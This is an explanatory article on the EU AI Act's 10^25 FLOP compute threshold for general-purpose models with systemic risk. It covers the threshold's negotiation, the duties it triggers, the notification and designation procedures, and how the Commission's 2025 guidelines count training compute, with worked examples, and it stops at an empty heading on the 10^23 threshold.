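# The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models, and the forecasts that it would become outdated

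## Where the number came from and what it triggers

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that people fail to control.

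Critics of the threshold made opposite predictions. In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had anticipated. Cornelia Kutterer, writing in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* shortly after the political agreement on the law, expected a threshold of this kind to "decay over time". She thought smaller models would become more powerful with less computing, so capable models would increasingly fall below it.

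The 10^25 rule uses the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capability, much as a speed limit uses speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. Both rules can be over-inclusive, covering cases that lack the feature they target, and under-inclusive, missing cases that have it. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour catches a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road, but misses a driver doing 45 past a school on black ice. Towns accept both errors because cameras can measure speed, but no instrument can measure danger.

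Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive, and that nobody can yet say with confidence how much risk goes with a given amount of computation. A single threshold can also have both problems at once. The AI company Cohere argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that regulators may overlook near-term risks from models below the threshold while burdening models above it that are no more dangerous. The predictions of over-inclusion and under-inclusion can therefore both be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

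### What the rule counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. An AI model consists largely of numerical values called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training as it works through a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process. Engineers use a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, for the number of operations a processor can perform each second, and writers on the Act sometimes confuse the two, as a footnote in Kutterer's article does.

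The figure 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI laboratories when the EU settled on the number, has a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 would therefore take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or about a thousand chips running at top speed for a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time because they use only part of the top speed.

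Clark estimated that reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million. He assumed Nvidia's newer H100 chips, rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their top speed, which gives roughly 3.5 million chip-hours and $7 million. He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs. His estimate covers only chip rental. The Commission, citing the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost at tens of millions of euros. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

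The rule applies only to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products by other companies. The large language models behind chatbots are the typical example. A program that only plays chess is not covered, however much compute was used to train it. According to the Commission's August 2025 announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the working criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language. A language model therefore comes under the Act's basic rules at around 10^23 FLOP and is presumed to come under the stricter ones at 10^25, a hundred times as much.

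### The negotiations of late 2023

Computing power entered the legislative debate late. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by their use and required little of companies that supplied the underlying models beyond cooperating with their customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every provider of a "foundation model", then the usual term for large general-purpose models. By autumn the Parliament and the Spanish government, which held the presidency of the Council (the body of national governments), wanted tiers instead, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models (Bareis, 2023). Industry resisted, and in an October paper Google (2023) called thresholds based on computing power, training data or user numbers unsuitable.

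On 10 November the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter regulation of these models. The three governments preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributed their change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. On 27 November negotiators for the Parliament and the Council again made no progress, Agence Europe reported in *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

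Ten days later they had a compromise text that automatically put every model above 10^25 FLOP in the "systemic" category. The news site Euractiv saw the document, and Open Future relayed its report on 7 December in *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal on the whole law late on Friday 8 December, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023).

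Kutterer reports that negotiators had considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. She traces the idea of a compute threshold to AI governance researchers. A July 2023 paper had offered 10^26, purely as an example, as the point above which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. She does not explain how the EU got from there to a figure ten times lower.

The Commission explained the figure at a press briefing on 11 December. According to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a TechCrunch report reproduced on techcom.pages.dev, officials had picked it to capture the most capable models then in existence and described it as an initial threshold. They also claimed that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would cover specific models such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Techzine, reporting on the briefing second hand in *EU lets AI developers determine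 whether to comply*, complained that it was still unclear whom the stricter rules were for.

The legislators explained their reasoning in Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, but people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release. When the Act entered into force, training compute was one of the relevant approximations of capability that regulators could use in the meantime. The legislators therefore set an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with tests of capability. The Commission has the power to amend the figure. This reasoning supports having a compute threshold, but it would support 10^24 or 10^26 equally well. The case for 10^25 in particular depends on the officials' remark about current frontier models.

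Heim and Koessler make the general case for compute thresholds more fully. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins and calculate it easily afterwards, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold usually also makes the model less capable, which discourages evasion. Because compute tracks spending, a high threshold spares small developers. But they defend the measure only as a first filter to help regulators choose which models to examine. Closer evaluation should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

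The officials wanted to capture the few leading models, and in December 2023 the threshold seems to have done so. When Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, published his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) two days after the deal, he knew of only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above the line. He thought that was too few and urged the Commission to lower the number. He wanted 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, models that in his view already demonstrated systemic risks. He disagreed with the officials' aim as much as with the figure, because he wanted to regulate every model capable of serious harm.

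The United States had set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order required companies above the threshold to notify the government, report how they secured their models and share the results of adversarial tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^26 cost about $104 million. Very few companies had then spent that much on a single model, whereas many had spent more than $10 million. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it would take only about twenty months to grow from the EU threshold to the American one.

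### Duties and dates

A provider, in the Act's terms, is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. It need not have its seat in Europe. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

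- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm), and document those tests;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
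- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second duty is the broadest. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, providers have to consider whether a model could contribute to a cyberattack or to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incident, manipulate people, or escape human control, and whether it endangers fundamental rights. A provider can rely on an industry code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Otherwise, it must show the Commission that its own means are adequate.

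A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. Because companies allocate chips long in advance, they usually know before training ends. The threshold matters especially to open-source developers, because providers of models below it are exempt from the documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public. The exemption does not apply above the threshold, and the Commission warns that a provider may then have to assess and mitigate the risks before publishing the model, because safeguards are harder to apply afterwards.

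It is uncertain how heavy a burden this is. Hacker cites a 2023 study by The Future Society, a think tank, that put expected compliance costs at roughly 1% of total development costs for models of about 10^24 FLOP. That estimate came before the Act had a final text or a code of practice. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists fines for non-compliance of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission may also demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, or have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

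The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 113, the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, but the provision on fines did not take effect then. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, providers of the most advanced models had to comply, and the AI Office received their information and discussed their practices with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It intends to keep trying these dialogues first and to use its formal powers only if they fail.

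The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The models that negotiators were considering in December 2023 therefore have the longest grace period.

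## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk

Article 51 places a general-purpose AI model in the stricter tier if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level, a decision called a designation.

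Under the first route, the legal condition is capability, and the 10^25 FLOP figure serves as evidence of it. The Act leaves it to the Commission to specify the tests that would measure capability. Until it does, regulators rely on the compute presumption in Article 51(2). In practice, the presumption has nearly replaced the capability condition, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the first route the "compute threshold condition".

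The compute threshold can capture models that do not pose systemic risk and miss models that do. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model above the threshold is an exception, and lets the Commission designate a model below it. Most of what is known about how these remedies work comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

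### Notification and the provider's objection

The Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, because later training can raise the total above the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures (the guidelines use 2.3 × 10^25 as an example) and describes how the provider arrived at it.

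A provider can therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. Under Article 52(2), the provider presents any objection to the classification together with the notification, so a company that notifies at the planning stage has to argue from forecasts. Under the guidelines, it can use predicted benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs to a larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture and number of parameters, the amount and treatment of its training data, and the tools it is expected to use.

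A provider can object that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or it can concede the capabilities and argue that the model still presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission has left little room for the second argument. It does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. For instance, a company cannot avoid the classification by showing that its model refuses to help with weapons, although it can count the refusals towards its duty to mitigate risks. The guidelines give no example of when the second argument would succeed.

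The first argument is more promising, but the provider carries the burden of proof. According to the European Commission, the provider's arguments must be substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Officials then compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. They look at actual or forecast benchmark scores and at how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model just above 10^25 FLOP than for one at fifty times that amount.

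Before rejecting the objection, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. It must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the objection. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Until the Commission accepts the objection, the provider must still evaluate its model, report incidents and secure its systems, even if the objection is sound.

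If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model does not pose systemic risk, the provider is released from the additional duties only from the day it learns of the decision. If the facts change substantially, or if the provider learns that the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, it must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition for classification.

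### Designation below the threshold

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can amend by delegated act. Recital 111, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists several of them:

- the quality or size of the training data;
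- the number of business users and end users;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its level of autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it has access to.

The number of parameters and the results of capability evaluations also count toward the classification. In an answer about AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text), the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Training compute does not reliably measure either. A developer can connect an existing model to a web browser, a payment account or a laboratory's ordering system with almost no further training.

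The user numbers measure a model's reach rather than its capability. If thousands of companies have built products on one model, a fault in it can affect all their customers, even if the model is not especially capable. Recital 111 accordingly mentions significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" alongside high-impact capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission relies on that definition when it allows a provider to show that a weak model poses no systemic risk, but it also warns that an accepted objection does not prevent a later designation. A model could therefore be removed from the tier because it lacks high-impact capabilities and later be returned to it because it is widely used.

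Under Article 52(1), the Commission can separately designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. The provider's duties then run from the moment the model met the condition that triggers notification, and the Commission may fine the provider. After a designation based on Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

A provider whose model has been designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

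### The scientific panel

Part of the scientific panel's role is to spot models that the Commission has missed. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must contain the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and a justification. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it, but the Commission is not obliged to designate it.

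Before voting, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if at least a third of the panel's members agree. The panel has to show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse it.

The rules for general-purpose models had applied for ten months before there was a panel to send an alert. The Commission called for candidates in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On its page about the panel, the Commission reports a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but mentions no qualified alert.

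### A moving standard and a fixed number

The Act targets models that match "the most advanced" ones, and those change every few months. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects the level that counts as high-impact capabilities to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. But the threshold for presuming that a model has these capabilities stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone amends it.

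The European Commission gives a reason to prefer a moving standard in its questions and answers. The most advanced models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art, while society may adapt to capabilities that have been around for longer. For example, once banks have learned to deal with cloned voices, another model that can clone a voice adds less risk than the first one did. The argument is weaker for harms where defences improve slowly. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become safer when a rival releases a better model, and it may become more dangerous as cheaper copies spread.

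The alternative is a fixed standard of danger. A regulator would decide which capabilities justify the stricter duties and apply those duties to every model with those capabilities, even if the leading models had become far more capable. Hacker relied on something like this standard when he asked for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in December 2023.

Under the moving standard, the threshold captures too many models if it includes some that are well behind the leaders, and too few if it misses one that equals them with less compute. Under a fixed standard of danger, it captures too many if it includes models that cannot do the harm in question, and too few if it misses any that can, even one that is two years behind the frontier. Counting the models above the threshold is not enough to tell whether it captures too many or too few under either standard. Fifty models above 10^25 FLOP would be far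 too many if the law were meant to cover only the leaders, but exactly right if all fifty could help build a weapon.

The two standards also require opposite changes to the threshold. In 2023 the threshold was about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. If the compute of leading models then grew fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler's figures suggest, keeping the threshold at half the leading model's compute would mean raising it to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. If instead 10^25 FLOP marked the point in 2023 at which models became dangerous, and the compute needed for the same abilities halved every year as algorithms improved (an illustrative rate), the right threshold after three years would be 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of about 500.

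The text of the Act mostly supports the moving standard, but it does not define how close to the leaders a model must be. Read literally, "match or exceed" might cover only the best model in the world and its equals. The Commission uses the looser phrase "amongst the most advanced" but gives neither a number of models nor a margin on any benchmark, so a provider six months behind the leaders cannot tell from the guidelines whether it is far enough behind to avoid classification.

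Article 52 also does not explain what happens to a model that later falls behind. Providers can request reassessment of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. They have no equivalent right for models classified through the compute presumption, to which they could object only when they notified the Commission. If a model was among the world's best in 2025 but is thoroughly outclassed by 2027, it no longer belongs in the tier under the moving standard, but its provider has no express procedure for removing it. The Commission could still release such models as a group by raising the threshold.

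### Two test cases

A language model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could score well below the leading models on every benchmark, perhaps because its data were repetitive or its engineers used outdated methods. The law would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities, because its training compute is 20% above the threshold.

Only the provider can start the correction. It has to notify the Commission and, in the same submission, explain why the presumption fails, with benchmark results or forecasts and a technical description of the model. Its case should be fairly strong, because the model is only slightly over the threshold and would have used about a fortieth of the compute of the leading models of the day if those used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Meanwhile, the company must carry out the duties it hopes to avoid. It may also be reluctant to tell a regulator in writing that its new product is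 far behind the competition. If it decides that complying costs less than contesting the classification, the model stays wrongly classified.

A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a few years from now could be more capable than any model of 2023 and still lag far behind its contemporaries. The Commission might then exempt it, even though it would be stronger than the models for which the legislators wrote the rule. The exemption would be correct under the Act's definition but harder to justify under a fixed standard of danger, and Hacker would presumably regard it as a failure.

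A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, might perform as well as the best models available. Under the wording of Article 51(1), it would already qualify as posing systemic risk because it has high-impact capabilities, even though it used too little compute for the Act to presume them. The Commission's guidelines confirm that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets this condition, but they also state in a footnote that only compute currently triggers the duty to notify. The trigger is different for companies that modify another company's systemic-risk model, but it is also based on compute. Benchmarks would become a trigger only if the Commission added them by delegated act. A provider that follows the guidelines therefore has no reason to notify the Commission about this model, and the Commission would be in a weak position to fine it for not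 doing so.

In practice the Commission has to start the process, either on its own or after an alert from the panel. It would be up to the Commission to show, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. Public benchmark results would be the easiest evidence to obtain, followed by the number of users and the model's performance with tools. Under Article 52(4) the Commission "may" designate a model, but the article does not require it to, even when the evidence is good.

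Regulators may also have less information about these models, because providers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duties, which include recording the computing resources used in training. The provider of a strong open-source model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have sent no notification and prepared no file for the regulator, and the Commission could not yet be enforcing any systemic-risk duties for that model. Anyone could have downloaded the model before the Commission designated it.

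The scheme therefore classifies a model above the threshold faster than it releases one, and it is slow to classify a model below the threshold. If a weak model is above the threshold, the delay in releasing it burdens a company that had at least some warning and can make its own case. The public bears the risk when a strong model is below the threshold, because an official or a panel of part-time experts must notice the model and assemble the evidence before it is classified.

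### What the public can see

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. It sets no date for the first edition. As of late 2026, there is no publicly known official list, designation of a model, or Commission decision on a provider's objection to its model's classification.

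A provider may still have objected without the public knowing. Providers notify the AI Office privately, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on objections. The Office evidently has some idea of which companies are in the tier, because the European Commission reports, in an explanation of its new enforcement powers, that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. It does not name their models.

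The AI Office was similarly reticent when it first used its formal powers in August 2026, sending requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, though Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, but such questions are not a published classification of any particular model. People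 outside the Commission still have to estimate training compute to work out which models are above the threshold.

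## How training compute is counted under the 2025 guidelines

Article 51(2) sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of "cumulative" training compute, but the Act gives no method for calculating the total. Two companies could train similar models and report different figures if one counted only its main training run and the other added the compute used to produce its training data. The Commission settled most such questions in an annex to its guidelines of 18 July 2025.

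Article 96(1) of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the law. The AI Office published a first draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), on 22 April and gave the public a month to respond. Hundreds of stakeholders responded, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The final text differs from the draft on several points that change the compute total.

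Because the guidelines are not binding, a company may defend a different way of counting before the Commission and then, if necessary, before the Court of Justice.

### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111, cumulative compute covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The recital gives three examples. Pre-training is the long first run on a large body of general data, in which the model acquires its broad abilities. Synthetic data generation means using a model to write material for later training. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts the model to particular tasks. The European Commission thought a complete list impossible because methods change too fast. As a general rule, it says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that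 directly updates the model's parameters.

Synthetic data need a separate rule because generating text does not change a model's parameters. A model generates each token (a word or part of a word) by running its input through its layers once, in what is called a forward pass. The Commission counts these passes if the resulting data are not publicly accessible, even when the developer discards the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. On hard mathematical problems, where most attempts fail, the discarded samples may take far more compute than the ones the developer keeps.

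A new model's total also includes the training compute of any existing models it was built from, whether the developer merged the parameters of several or trained one further.

The Commission lists six kinds of compute that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell them apart from other public data;
- evaluations and adversarial testing, which diagnose a model without improving it;
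- exploratory research and failed experiments that helped only through what people learned from them;
- training a "parent" model for use in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers;
- repeating intermediate calculations to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation probably matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, fifty times the threshold, and the student took 3 × 10^24, including the compute the parent used to generate the training data. Only the 3 × 10^24 counts for the student, which puts it below a third of the threshold, although many of its abilities come from the parent. If the developer had merged the parent's parameters into the new model, the whole 5 × 10^26 would have counted. The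 Commission does not explain the difference. One practical reason may be that developers often distil from other companies' models and cannot know how much compute went into them, but the exclusion also covers a company's own models.

The AI Office first proposed to leave out research, prototyping and small test runs that took place before the large pre-training run. Under the final text, whether such work counts depends on how it helped produce the model. If a company makes fifty small runs to find the best mixture of data and then discards the resulting models, it can leave those runs out, because they contributed only what its staff learned from them. The total therefore covers the compute used to make one model, which can be well below what the company used in developing it. It also leaves out the compute used when people run the model.

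### Estimating from parameters and data

Providers may use any estimation method that is accurate enough, and the Commission describes two. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in each. A full training pass consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter. For large language models of the standard transformer design, the calculation simplifies to:

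C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. The guidelines cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) for the formula.

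The Commission describes an unnamed model, Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens would stay below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

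The formula suits "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many developers now build mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the model. If a mixture has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all trillion parameters into the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold. The AI Office's draft avoided this error by defining P as the number of parameters active in each pass. The final text defines P as the total number of parameters and limits the formula to "some dense" models. Developers of mixtures have to count the operations per pass themselves, which in practice also means using the active parameters.

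Under a footnote, the model must also be "large", meaning that it has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. A billion-parameter model easily meets this condition even with a million-token input, so the condition excludes almost no models. The Commission appears to have copied it incorrectly from Kaplan and colleagues, who applied it to the width of a model's layers, which is typically in the thousands. Developers who train on very long inputs may therefore need to add operations that the formula leaves out, even if their models meet the footnote's condition.

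### Estimating from chips and time

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second, and U is their utilisation, the average share of that peak they achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider does the calculation for each period and adds the results.

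The European Commission bases its compute estimate for Model H, a language model with a billion parameters, on 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, that would amount to 1.32 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's estimate is 6.5 × 10^23, which implies a utilisation of about 49%. The guidelines say only that utilisation is "as previously", apparently referring to the 50% the Commission assumes for Model B, an image generator. Exactly 50% would give 6.6 × 10^23, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

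Utilisation is the hardest of these inputs for an outsider to know. A company can measure it on its own machines, but anyone estimating a competitor's compute has to guess it. Both the draft and the final guidelines include a compute estimate for an image model with a recorded training time of 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. In April the AI Office assumed 56% utilisation and obtained 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In July the Commission assumed 50% and obtained about 10^23, but reported no new information about the model's training.

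Providers must also count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips work faster when they represent numbers with fewer digits. An H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. The Commission uses the 16-bit speed for Model H. Clark's estimate that 10^25 FLOP takes 3.5 million chip-hours is correct only at the 8-bit speed. At the 16-bit speed and his 40% utilisation, the training would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million before his allowance for failed runs. Switching to 8-bit training therefore roughly halves the cost of reaching the threshold.

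### The margin of error and the moment of estimation

An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. In its draft, the AI Office presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. That limit would have been hard to meet. When the AI Office applied both methods to a model with 1.1 billion parameters in the same draft, the results were 1.98 × 10^22 and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

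The 30% margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because 30% below 3.8 × 10^25 is still 2.7 × 10^25, but it can decide the outcome for a model near the threshold. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 is acceptable even if the true figure is as high as 1.17 × 10^25, so a provider can follow the guidelines and still fail to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. The presumption in Article 51(2) has no margin and applies to the compute actually used, so an honest underestimate might help the provider avoid a fine but would not change the model's classification.

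Under the draft guidelines, a provider's estimate before training covered only the pre-training run. The AI Office reasoned that pre-training still accounted for the "vast majority" of the total and that companies might not yet know how much compute they would use later. Under the final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the estimate covers the whole cumulative amount. If a company already plans enough later training to take its model over 10^25 FLOP, it must now notify the Commission before pre-training instead of waiting until the total approaches the threshold. It files the notification through EU SEND, a confidential platform.

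The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including training after release, as part of the same model's life. Under the draft guidelines, a provider's own update could become a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The final text dropped that rule, so a company that keeps improving one base model for two years keeps adding to the same compute total. Recital 111, however, mentions only work done "prior to deployment". The Commission might answer that each update has its own deployment, but the guidelines do not address the point.

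### A model that crosses the threshold after pre-training

A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters shows how later training stages can determine a model's classification. Its developer pre-trains it on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and leaves it 16% below the threshold. The model then generates 2 trillion tokens of practice solutions, and the developer fine-tunes it on the best 200 billion. During reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. The model generates 6 trillion tokens in this stage, and the developer uses 1.5 trillion of them to update the parameters.

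Generation needs only forward passes, so it costs about 2 operations per parameter and token, against 6 for training.

| Stage | Calculation | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Running total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 14 × 10^12 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| Writing practice solutions | 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 0.40 | 8.80 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of them | 6 × 10^11 × 0.2 × 10^12 | 0.12 | 8.92 |
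| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12 | 1.20 | 10.12 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 | 0.90 | 11.02 |

The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model crosses the threshold while generating attempts. If the developer counted only the passes that update parameters, it would get 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that the stricter rules did not apply. The guidelines have no separate rule for attempts made during reinforcement learning. But these attempts are privately generated training material, so the rule on synthetic data should cover them, including the three-quarters the developer discarded.

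If the developer planned all this from the start, it should notify the Commission before pre-training. If it adds the reinforcement learning later because the model performed worse than expected, the two-week notification period starts when it knows the total will pass 10^25. Any estimate above about 8.5 × 10^24 would be within 30% of the true figure, so the developer could still in good faith estimate the total at 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. Its tracking of actual compute use should reveal the error by the end of training.

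The total also depends on where the practice solutions came from. If a dense model with a trillion parameters had written them, generating them would have taken ten times as much compute, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would have crossed the threshold before any reinforcement learning. When the larger model belongs to another company, the developer may not know its size or how many outputs were discarded. The AI Office acknowledged this problem in its draft and allowed reasonable estimates. If the developer had taken the solutions from a public dataset, it could have left out the compute used to generate them, although in this example the total would still be 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

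### The lower threshold of 10^23

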